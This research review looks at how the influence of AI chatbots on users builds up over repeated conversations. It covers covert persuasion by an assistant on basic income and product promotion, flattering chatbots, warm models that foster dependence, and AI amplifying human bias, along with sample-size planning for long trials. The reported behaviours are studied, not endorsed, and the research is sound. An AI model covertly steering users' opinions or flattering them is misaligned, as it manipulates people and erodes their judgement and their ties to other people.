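The rarity of opportunities for persuasion is a good reason to doubt that assistants are changing many votes at present, but it may not last. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that these opportunities may grow as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives. A stronger attempt might also have more effect, since they tested a mild instruction without special training, and their assistant passed up most of its openings. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which people should be easy to move, paid participants to keep talking and added features that steered them towards economics. A company trying the same thing on a more divisive issue could have less success.

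Influence also needn't be political or consist of arguments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that effects outside the laboratory look smaller. But Linch defines influence much more broadly, to include building relationships, shaping preferences and directing attention. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, adds that AI is reasonably likely to surpass the most persuasive humans in the near future. Linch fears that it could then spread false beliefs or entrench preferences that people wouldn't have reached by careful reflection. The eight-week experiment can't refute this forecast about future systems, but no multi-week trial supports it yet.

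A survey of opinions could also miss changes in what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared ways of instructing an AI to persuade and found that the ones that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to act, for instance by signing a petition. The UBI experiment measured only attitudes, so its effect on behaviour could have been smaller or larger than 0.034 SD suggests.

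The argument about exposure is most convincing for subjects that users seldom raise. An assistant promoting a policy has to wait for a relevant conversation, but one with a slant on diets, medicines or household products can express it whenever the user asks about them. The researchers could have the recipe assistant recommend its lemonade on any day they chose, because people were already asking it for advice about dinner. In the pilot, where the researchers made sure the subject came up, the covert effect was about five times as large as the effect over eight weeks in which the assistant had to wait for a chance to mention UBI.

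## Multi-session trials of trust, closeness and judgement

The opinion trials measured whether people had changed their minds about a subject such as UBI. Repeated conversations could also change how people feel about the assistant, which may alter the effect of what it tells them later. If trust grows, the same argument could change a person's opinion more in the tenth week than in the first.

In the decay model with a one-day half-life, daily conversations that each add 2 points level off at a total of 4. If growing trust gradually doubled the effect of each conversation, a form of compounding, the total would rise to 8. A researcher who tested only newcomers would measure the first 2 points correctly but underestimate the long-run total by half.

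Trust may not grow nearly that much. In the UBI experiment, average trust in the assistant rose by only about 5 percent in the first four weeks. If the effect of each conversation rose in proportion to trust, it would grow from 2 points to 2.1.

### Whether familiarity makes an argument more persuasive

To test the link directly, researchers would randomly assign some people to several weeks of ordinary conversation with an assistant and others to none, then have the assistant make the same argument to everyone. No published trial appears to have done this. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the people who had the overt conversation about UBI had already used the assistant for twelve weeks, but no group of newcomers had the same conversation, so we can't tell whether the twelve weeks made a difference.

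Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, looked for a link between closeness and persuasion within a single 15-minute chat. Their 120 participants made small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which also told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later they received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot posing as an expert, or from a web page. All three corrections worked about equally well on average. People who felt more connected to Drew changed their minds more, but only when the correction came from Drew.

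We would expect this pattern if closeness makes a message more persuasive. However, Sen and Lee didn't randomise closeness, and they measured it after the correction. Some people may have warmed to Drew because its correction convinced them.

### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how people's feelings about a chatbot change from day to day. Participants talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers analysed data from 992 participants who finished. Each daily session counts as one dose.

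The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The first kept no information between sessions, the second received summaries of earlier sessions, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand.

In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and more useful. With the chatbot that kept no information, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points over the five days. Judging from the published standard errors, that is roughly a third of the usual spread between people. Competence and usefulness ratings each rose by 0.14 points per session. Neither kind of personalisation made any of the three ratings rise significantly faster.

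Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure. But everyone in the trial talked to an AI every day, so the trial can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of anything else that changed during the week. For example, people may give friendlier answers as they get used to a questionnaire.

The topics also changed. The first was what participants valued in a healthy relationship, the fourth was a time when someone had hurt them, and the fifth was how to plan a difficult conversation. If everyone discussed the topics in that order, the chatbot may have seemed closer and more useful later because the topics had become more personal and practical. However, participants' ratings of the appropriateness of the chatbot's replies hardly changed, which counts against a general drift towards kinder ratings.

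A group that first used the chatbot on the fifth day would have helped show whether repeated exposure made people feel closer to it. If that group felt as close after one session as the others did after five, repeated exposure could not be the cause.

For broader attitudes, the researchers could have surveyed people who didn't use the chatbot as a comparison. Participants ended the week 0.74 points more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Both changes could come from using the AI or from spending a week thinking about relationship problems.

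Comparisons between the three chatbots are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. After the first session, participants were less willing to follow advice from the personalised chatbots than from the ordinary one, by 0.34 points for the chatbot with memory and 0.39 points for the one with a profile. In the fitted trend, the gap for the profile chatbot is about 0.19 points by the fifth session, so a one-session study would have overstated the disadvantage of using a profile.

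Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people resist a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the result for the chatbot with memory, because it had nothing to remember on the first day. As they acknowledge, its instructions also differed from the ordinary chatbot's, and this may have made its advice less welcome.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical support could then do harm.

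Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one (0.19 SD). Ibrahim and colleagues report that this difference emerged early and persisted through all three weeks, so it doesn't seem to have kept growing with each conversation. Because participants had four conversations a week, the weekly surveys can't show whether the first conversation was enough to produce it.

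Participants in both the neutral and flattering groups felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. This feeling grew faster in the flattering group, widening the gap between the groups. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase can't have come from stored information about the users. The users may have become better at explaining themselves, or more comfortable doing so. No other rating that participants gave after each conversation rose over the three weeks. Their mood and certainty about their own views stayed level or fell slightly.

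People with the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. This comparison doesn't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. The group without a chatbot is of limited help because its members answered only the first and last surveys, which give no weekly trend.

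A separate experiment by the same researchers measured the effect of a single conversation. After talking to a flattering chatbot about a problem, 592 people rated how they expected a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative to go. Compared with people who had talked to a neutral chatbot, they expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). The three-week trial measured different outcomes, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, its effects after 12 conversations were about the same size as these, and they should have been far larger if each conversation had added the same amount.

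### A month of warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user and how often people talked to it. They call the first variable the dose. In this report, each conversation is one dose, and their variable is the strength of that dose.

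To change the strength, Kirk and colleagues used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal calculations to make a behaviour more or less common. Adding their vector to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B produced more humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They tested five settings from −1 to +1, with 0 as the model's normal behaviour.

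In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or public policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

People found the moderately warm version (+0.5) most engaging, became most attached to it, and were most likely to want AI companionship in future after using it. The warmest version scored lower on all three measures. The study tested only five settings, so these effects could peak anywhere between normal behaviour and the maximum. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was as warm as a setting of about +0.28, not far below the +0.5 version.

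The pattern over time depended on what the researchers asked. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Average difference, warmer minus colder | Trend over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
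| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |

A one-session study would have overstated the warmer versions' lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. People tired of the warmer versions a little with every session and came to like the colder ones more than they had at first. If both trends had continued at those rates, the advantage would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions.

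Kirk and colleagues interpret falling enjoyment alongside growing sadness at parting as an early sign of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. The evidence that attachment kept growing is weaker than it first appears, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants may have been reacting to the end of the study and of their daily access to the chatbot.

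The researchers also looked at each participant's trends and found that 23 percent came to want the AI more while liking it less. That share isn't remarkable by itself. About 68 percent wanted the AI more over time and 41 percent liked it less, so 28 percent would show both trends if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence, and it implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

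The second trial seems to provide the comparison needed to study accumulation, between one conversation and twenty. After a month of conversations, people with the warmer versions were 5.8 points keener on future AI companionship than people with the colder ones. A month after a single conversation, the difference was 1.3 points and not significant. Beliefs about whether AI is conscious followed the same pattern, with differences of 4.9 and 0.9 points.

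But the people in the month-long trial answered at the end of their daily conversations, while the others answered a month after their only one. The effect of a single conversation might have been just as large at first and then faded, and the last of the twenty conversations might account for all of the 5.8 points. To separate accumulation from fading, the researchers would have needed a third group that had its only conversation at the end of the month. They also acknowledge that they didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

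The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and Akbulut also found changes in different directions. People felt less connected and understood over four weeks in Kirk's trial, more understood over three weeks in Ibrahim's, and closer to the chatbot over five days in Akbulut's. The models, topics and questions all differed, and Llama-3.1-70B is smaller and older than the leading assistants. Talking to the same AI repeatedly therefore doesn't always make people feel closer to it, and we can't assume that it will when forecasting growing persuasion.

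### Companion chatbots and fading novelty

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) gave its control group a different daily activity, which solves part of the problem in the Google DeepMind trial. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups did this for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 people finished.

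The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed smaller ones.

On a five-point scale, the chatbot group wanted company and support more than the word-game group after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not after three. In a two-week trial, the effect would have looked stable. The early differences may also have been due to chance, since comparing several outcomes on several days can produce a few significant results even when there is no real effect.

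People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their social lives more, with a correlation of 0.52. The word-game players who saw their game as more humanlike also reported larger effects (0.33), even though people don't form friendships with word games. Part of both correlations probably comes from some people giving higher ratings to everything, but the Replika result could also mean that a chatbot has more influence on people who treat it as a person.

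Guingrich and Graziano also discuss a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, in which people chatted with a chatbot seven times over three weeks and their attraction to it fell as the novelty wore off. The study had no control group, and it predates ChatGPT, so its chatbot may have become repetitive sooner than a current one would. Other research they discuss suggests that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form. This fits the finding by Kirk and colleagues that people settled on seeing the AI as a friend or a tool within the first week.

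People may also bring their expectations from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions chatted once a week for four weeks with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. This looks like growth towards a level that each person had already reached with another AI. It may matter for pretreatment, since someone who already has a close relationship with one assistant might reach the same point with a new one unusually fast.

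### Learning the errors of a biased AI

An AI can influence people's judgement without closeness or arguments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people pick up an AI's errors by working alongside it.

1. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.
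2. The researchers trained an image-recognition AI on those answers. It exaggerated the error and answered "more sad" about 65 percent of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 more, in six blocks, with the AI. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs.

The AI exaggerated the error because the human answers were inconsistent. When many answers look random, an AI can improve its predictions by choosing the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the AI on two other sets of labels, both with 53 percent marked "more sad". The AI learned only the 3-point bias when the labels were otherwise correct, but answered "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

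The new participants showed almost no bias when working alone, answering "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. With the AI, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7 percent in the first block to 61.4 percent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same faces, so they weren't copying it. They had learned either to see the faces as sadder or just to answer "more sad" more often. Each dose, one judgement followed by the AI's answer, took a few seconds.

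Glickman and Sharot tested whether a human partner would have the same effect by replacing the AI's answers with those of people who had studied the first group's answers. In two other versions, they misled participants about who their partner was. Each version had 50 participants.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in block 1 | "More sad" in block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
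| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | Average of 51.5% over all blocks | No significant growth |

The human partners were much less biased than the AI. They answered "more sad" about 55 percent of the time, so participants had less bias to learn from them. Comparing the first and last rows therefore doesn't show that people learn more readily from a machine than from a human with the same bias. The first two rows are a fairer test because the answers in both came from the same AI, and participants' bias grew more when they knew the answers came from an AI.

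The researchers then had people estimate what percentage of moving dots were going right. They programmed one algorithm to overestimate by about 25 points. Over five blocks with it, 50 participants came to overestimate by an average of 5 points, and the error grew by about 1 point per block. Another 50 people worked with an accurate algorithm, and their estimates became steadily more accurate. An AI's growing influence can therefore be beneficial if the AI is right. In a related experiment, people underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them.

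### Compounding or learning that levels off

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into large ones. Their figures fit ordinary learning at least as well as they fit compounding. If someone gradually learned to answer as the AI does, their answers would shift quickly at first and then level off near the AI's rate of 65 percent. The table compares the measurements from the faces task with three curves that all pass through the first and last blocks.

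| Curve | Block 1 | Block 6 | Average of blocks 1–6 | Block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 50.7% | 61.4% | 56.3% | Not tested |
| Compounding (bias grows 70% per block) | 50.7% | 61.4% | 54.4% | Over 100% |
| Even growth | 50.7% | 61.4% | 56.1% | 74% |
| Learning that levels off at 65% | 50.7% | 61.4% | 57.0% | 64.5% |

The measured average is closest to even growth and furthest from compounding, but its standard error is 1.1 points, so this is weak evidence and can't distinguish even growth from learning. After five blocks of the dots task, people were still so far from the algorithm's 25-point error that learning would also look like even growth at that stage. Six more blocks could have distinguished the two, because their curves are about 10 points apart by then.

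For the influence to compound, the AI would also have to change in response to the people it had influenced. In these experiments, the researchers trained the AI once, on the first group's answers, so its bias stayed the same however biased its later partners became. The experiments therefore covered one pass around the loop, from people to AI and back to people. A second pass would require training a new AI on the answers of the people who had reached 61 percent, and then having others work with it. The simulated chatbot in the belief-spiral model, by contrast, adapts to its user at every reply.

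Companies train assistants partly on what users prefer, so a feedback loop between user preferences and assistant behaviour could form outside the laboratory. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three chatbots for a few minutes each, and 54.6 percent said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on such first impressions favours behaviour whose appeal fades with longer use. An experiment with a fixed model can't measure this feedback, which would take place over months and across many users.

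Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the learned bias lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes a relevant earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which participants made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI and kept repeating its errors after the help ended. The criteria were clear and people could do the task well without assistance, so they could have noticed that the AI was wrong.

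## What it takes to measure accumulation and saturation

Baum and colleagues designed one of the few experiments that could in principle show whether persuasion accumulates. In November 2017, they surveyed an online sample of Americans in two consecutive weeks and gave them a short article to read each time. One article supported legalising marijuana and looked like an MSNBC story, another opposed it and looked like a Fox News story, and a third was about grocery shopping. The researchers compared people who read a partisan article in both weeks with people who read about groceries first and a partisan article second.

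Two partisan articles did not have a reliably larger effect than one, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference. Each week, half of the participants chose their own article, so only 1,194 people had both articles assigned at random. They were split among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 readers each. The margin of error for two Fox News articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, a range that includes a strong build-up, no build-up and a strong backlash.

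Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people a better experiment would need. Even if two Fox News articles had twice the effect of one, a study with three groups (two articles, one or none) would need 11,028 people, and a study with all nine combinations would need 33,083. They later raised these figures to 12,146 and 36,439. They also expect a second article to add less than the first, which would raise the required numbers further. They concluded that accumulation is "effectively unknowable" from experiments most researchers could afford.

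### How many people a two-dose experiment needs

The outlook is better for conversations with AI, because a single dose has a larger effect. The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To compare the averages of two equal groups, they need about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from 80 percent power. Halving d quadruples the number of people needed.

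In the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues found that one overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD. If a second conversation adds half as much, a group that has had two will differ from a group that has had one by 0.18 SD, and the formula gives about 484 people per group. If it adds only a quarter as much, the difference is 0.09 SD and each group needs about 1,940 people.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Baum and colleagues. Their Fox News article moved opinion by 0.139 SD, so if a second article moved it by the same amount again, the formula would give about 810 people per group, or 2,440 in three groups. Their figure is four and a half times as large, probably because they expressed the effect of two articles as a multiple of the effect of one. A test of that multiple also has to allow for error in the one-article estimate, which raises the required sample three-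 to fivefold when the true multiple is two.

If the same formula is applied to both cases, a study would need about 810 people per group to detect a doubling of the article's effect and 121 to detect a doubling of the AI conversation's effect. Baum and colleagues note that their experiment would have been large enough if one article had twice the effect, but they thought much larger effects highly unlikely. The overt conversation had more than two and a half times the effect of their article.

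If the first conversation took place a month before the second, some of its effect will have faded by the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that about 40 percent of an AI conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the first conversation would contribute only 0.14 SD even if the two effects simply added up, and a study would need about 760 people per group to detect it.

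### What baseline measures save and dropout costs

Asking people for their opinion beforehand makes a study's estimates much more precise, because only the variation in later answers that earlier answers can't predict counts as noise. If earlier answers explain three-quarters of the variation in later ones, the study needs only a quarter as many people for the same precision.

The UBI experiment came close to this. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each participant's opinion, along with their trust in the assistant and how much they had used it. The standard error of the stealth effect was 0.018 SD, compared with about 0.040 from the simple formula for groups of that size. Their 2,566 respondents therefore gave roughly the same precision as 10,000 would have without baseline measures.

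But dropout increases the number of people researchers have to recruit. In the UBI experiment, 81 percent of participants answered the final survey, so researchers would have to start with about 600 people per group to finish with 484. In one of Baum and colleagues' later experiments, only 38 percent returned after a week. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 1,275 per group.

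| A second conversation adds | People per group, simple formula | If baseline answers explain three-quarters of the variation | With baseline answers and 19% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first (0.36 SD) | 121 | 30 | 37 |
| Half as much (0.18 SD) | 484 | 121 | 150 |
| A quarter as much (0.09 SD) | 1,940 | 484 | 600 |

The last column is optimistic for a long study. Older opinions predict current ones less well, so the saving shrinks with time, while dropout usually grows. Testing several outcomes or groups also requires a stricter limit on false alarms. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30 SD, more than twice the 174 that the formula gives, because they wanted 90 percent power and corrected for multiple tests.

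None of this makes it possible to measure how faint influence accumulates. The stealth assistant moved opinion by 0.034 SD in eight weeks. If another eight weeks added half as much, a study would need about 54,000 people per group to detect the increase, or more than 10,000 with good baseline measures. A researcher could still compare a year of faint influence with none, but could not work out how much each month contributed.

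### Groups that tell the curves apart

Two groups are enough to test whether a second conversation adds anything, but a dose-response curve requires more groups. In a twelve-week trial, for example, everyone could talk to the same assistant once a week. In some weeks the assistant would argue for a policy, and in the others it would discuss something neutral. Everyone would spend the same amount of time with it, and the groups would differ only in how many persuasive conversations they had and when. A zero-dose group would have twelve neutral conversations.

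The table gives the effects that five simple models predict for the other groups, compared with the zero-dose group. One unit is the immediate effect of a single conversation. In the steady-fading model, the effect halves every four weeks. In the residue model, 60 percent of each effect disappears within a week and the rest is permanent. In the refreshing model, the effect also halves every four weeks, but a new conversation restores it to one unit instead of adding another. In the logarithmic and low-ceiling models, effects don't fade, and the low-ceiling model caps the total effect at 1.5 units.

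| Persuasive conversations | Steady fading | Residue | Refreshing | Logarithmic | Low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in week 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One, in week 1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four, in weeks 9 to 12 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Four, in weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Twelve, one every week | 5.5 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
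| Twelve, measured again eight weeks later | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The group with one conversation in week 12 is the most important comparison, and the trials by Kirk and colleagues lacked it. Its members have their last persuasive conversation at the same time as the groups with four and twelve conversations, so any extra effect in those groups must come from the earlier conversations. The group with one conversation in week 1 shows how much of the effect fades when no more persuasive conversations follow.

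Varying the spacing between conversations can show whether their effects fade steadily or leave a permanent residue, which is hard to tell by varying only the number of conversations. If effects fade steadily, four conversations in a row have a larger total effect than four spread over ten weeks, because less of the first conversation's effect has faded by the end. If each conversation leaves a fixed residue, the spacing makes no difference. With an effect of 0.36 SD per conversation, steady fading would produce a difference of about 0.35 SD between the two schedules, which a trial could detect with roughly 125 people per group. With the 0.168 SD that the covert social media pilot produced, the trial would need about 570 per group.

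A study with four conversations can't distinguish a residue from a logarithmic curve, because the two predict nearly the same total, 2.2 and 2.3 units. After twelve conversations the predictions are 5.4 and 3.7, which are far enough apart to distinguish. The twelve-conversation group would also reveal wear-out if its total were lower than that of the four-conversation groups.

The delayed survey shows whether repetition makes an effect larger, longer-lasting or both. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of 2,588 people, compared one persuasive message with three, sent either two days or a week apart. Right after the last message, three messages had moved opinion no further than one. A week later, 83 percent of the effect of three messages remained, compared with 32 percent for a single message. After eight weeks the difference was gone, and only 6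 to 8 percent of people remained persuaded. The first survey alone would have suggested that repetition does nothing, while the one-week survey alone would have suggested that it more than doubles the effect.

To find out why a curve levels off, the trial needs two versions of the twelve-conversation group, one in which the assistant repeats the same arguments every week and one in which it brings new ones. If both groups' views stop shifting at the same point, people have probably moved as far as they are willing to go. If only the group hearing repeated arguments stops shifting or reverses, the cause is more likely to be familiarity or boredom. The researchers would have to shuffle the order of the new arguments between participants, because using the best argument first would flatten the curve by itself.

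That makes seven groups. At 484 people each, about 3,400 would have to finish, and about 4,200 would have to start if dropout matched the UBI experiment. That starting number isn't far above the 3,534 people in the two trials by Kirk and colleagues. So Baum and colleagues' pessimism doesn't apply to overt AI persuasion, provided that later conversations add at least half as much as the first. If they add a quarter as much, the same design needs about 13,600 people to finish, or 3,400 with excellent baseline measures.

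The table also treats each model separately, but people are likely to fit a mix of them. Their opinions could fade and approach a ceiling at the same time, and researchers fitting a curve would then have to estimate both rates from the same few groups.

### Giving everyone the same treatment afterwards

Internet companies have a similar problem when they change a website, because users' first reactions may change over months as they learn what to expect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether people develop *ads blindness*, meaning that they learn to ignore search advertisements.

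The difficulty is that a difference between two groups seeing different advertisements mixes two things. People click more or less because the advertisements in front of them differ, and also because months of exposure have changed their habits. The second effect is usually much smaller. Google separated them in three stages:

1. Both groups see the ordinary advertisements, which checks that they behave alike.
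2. For a few months, one group sees a changed version, such as more advertisements per page.
3. Both groups see the same advertisements again. Any difference in clicks during this *post-period* must come from what the earlier exposure did to the users.

A post-period measures the change only at the end. To follow the change as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues also picked a new random set of users every day, showed them the changed version for that day only, and compared them with people who had seen it for weeks. Both groups saw the same advertisements that day but differed in what they had seen before. Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off. Based on the results, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

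Both methods would work for AI. At the end of the twelve weeks, everyone could use the same neutral assistant for two weeks while the researchers measured how often they returned to it and how much they trusted it. Everyone could then have an identical persuasive conversation on a new subject, with a survey before and after. If people with twelve earlier persuasive conversations changed their opinions more than people with none, repeated exposure would have made them easier to persuade, and if they changed them less, more resistant. Comparing only their final opinions couldn't show either effect.

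Researchers could also adapt the daily comparison. Each week, they could give some people from the zero-dose group their first persuasive conversation and compare them with people who are on their fifth or tenth that week. Those taken from the zero-dose group could not return to it, so it would need to start out larger than the others.

The measurement period after treatment has to be short when the outcome is an opinion, because part of the effect fades while researchers measure it. A difference that has disappeared after a month may have been large on the first day.

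### Ways a long study can mislead

Researchers can measure accumulation more reliably by comparing groups by the number of conversations they were assigned, rather than the number they actually had. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, use experiments at Microsoft to explain why. The users who have seen a new feature on five different days are probably the most loyal ones, so an effect that seems to change between the first day and the fifth may only reflect who is left in the sample. In an AI trial, a warning sign would be that people who went on to have more conversations already gave different answers before their first one. When groups are compared by assignment, people who skip sessions make the estimated effect smaller, but they don't bias it in an unknown direction.

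Selective dropout can hide harm completely. Suppose twelve persuasive conversations move 80 people towards a policy by 5 points and irritate another 20, who move 10 points away from it. The true average shift is 2 points towards the policy. If the irritated people drop out before the final survey, the researchers will report an average shift of 5 points.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, simulated a similar case using real click records and an invented reaction to extra advertisements on a streaming service. Clicks rose in the first week, but enough users left that total clicks over time were clearly lower. The change looked harmless in the estimated long-run effect on those who stayed, which was close to zero.

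Unequal response rates between groups are the obvious sign of this problem. In the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues found that the rates in the three groups were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. But different kinds of people can leave each group in equal numbers, so they also checked whether those who remained had similar characteristics in every group. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed one of the five daily sessions, so their results describe people who were willing to continue. A long trial would do better to keep paying people for surveys after they stop using the assistant.

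Surveys can also change the opinions they measure. Someone who answers the same question every week may start thinking about the subject, or may remember and repeat last week's answer. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they thought their partner was human, because the question could have affected later conversations. If the zero-dose group's answers drift, or vary less and less from week to week, the questions may be responsible. Researchers can test this by surveying a random part of each group only at the end.

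The answer scale itself can produce a plateau. On the 100-point scale for the free bus plan, one standard deviation was 28 points, so twelve conversations that each added 0.36 SD would add up to 121 points. Once people reached the end of the scale, persuasion would seem to have stopped working on them. When the scale causes the plateau, many answers cluster at its end, and the curve flattens first among people who started near that end. Baum and colleagues reduced the problem by combining many questions about marijuana into one measure. Studying people who start near the middle of the scale also helps, though the results may not hold for people with firm views.

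By the sixth conversation about the same policy, most participants will have guessed what the study is about. They may then give the answers they think the researchers want, or deliberately avoid them. Because people with more conversations have more chances to guess, this can distort the dose-response curve in either direction. The researchers should ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was testing, and check whether correct guesses were more common among people who had more conversations. The neutral conversations in the twelve-week design help hide the study's purpose. A separate survey that appears to come from another study would hide it further, but the researchers should tell participants about this deception afterwards.

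A company can also update its model during a study. Hohnhold and colleagues found that routine changes to Google's systems could swamp the long-run effects they were looking for, and that statistical adjustment didn't solve this. An update would show up as a jump on the same date in every group, however many doses people had received. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by using an open-weight model, which nobody can change from outside. In the UBI experiment, the instruction to the assistant stayed the same, but the researchers added features partway through, so the weekly results don't show the effect of a steady dose.

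### What twelve weeks cannot show about five years

Even a perfectly run twelve-week trial can provide little evidence about the effects of years of use. Suppose the effect of each weekly conversation has a half-life of six months. After twelve weeks, the total effect would be 10.4 times that of one conversation, compared with 12 times if effects never faded. Few trials could distinguish those totals, but after five years they would be 38 and 260 times the effect of one conversation.

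Sadeghi and colleagues recommend running an experiment until its effect has settled, and extrapolating a curve if it hasn't. In the six-month example, the total after twelve weeks is only 27 percent of its final level and is still growing almost linearly, so the data would hardly constrain the extrapolation. Google's curves were more trustworthy because most of the learning had happened within the study.

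A longer trial would help with fading, but not with everything that changes over five years. People move, marry, retire and encounter the other side's arguments. Assistants change even faster. If researchers kept the same model for all five years, they would be measuring the influence of an obsolete one, but they couldn't attribute the results to any particular system if they allowed updates. The trial would also leave participants' friends and newspapers largely unaffected, whereas if millions of people used a slanted assistant, they would influence one another and the assistant's critics would respond.

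### Limits on sustained covert influence

The studies of most practical interest are also the hardest to justify, because measuring how hidden influence accumulates would require researchers to exert it on people for months without telling them what it was. In the UBI experiment, participants consented to possible persuasion on an undisclosed subject, and the ethics boards of Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. Such consent is easier to defend for a few sentences about basic income than for a year of arguments about vaccines or a marriage.

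Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing subjects on which reasonable people disagree, limiting the assistant to accurate claims, and watching for harm during the trial. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants continuously. In a two-day pilot before their main study, Akbulut and colleagues found that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions. They also told all participants afterwards which chatbot they had used and why, and let them have their data deleted.

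An explanation at the end may not undo the influence, though, because beliefs or habits formed over months of conversations could persist even after people learn that they came from an experiment. A careful researcher would follow up after the explanation to check whether the effect had gone, and would set in advance a level of harm at which the trial stops. Microsoft did something similar on a small scale when it ended a test on its news page after a changed button seemed to be confusing users. Such a rule protects participants, but it leaves the largest and most harmful doses unmeasured.

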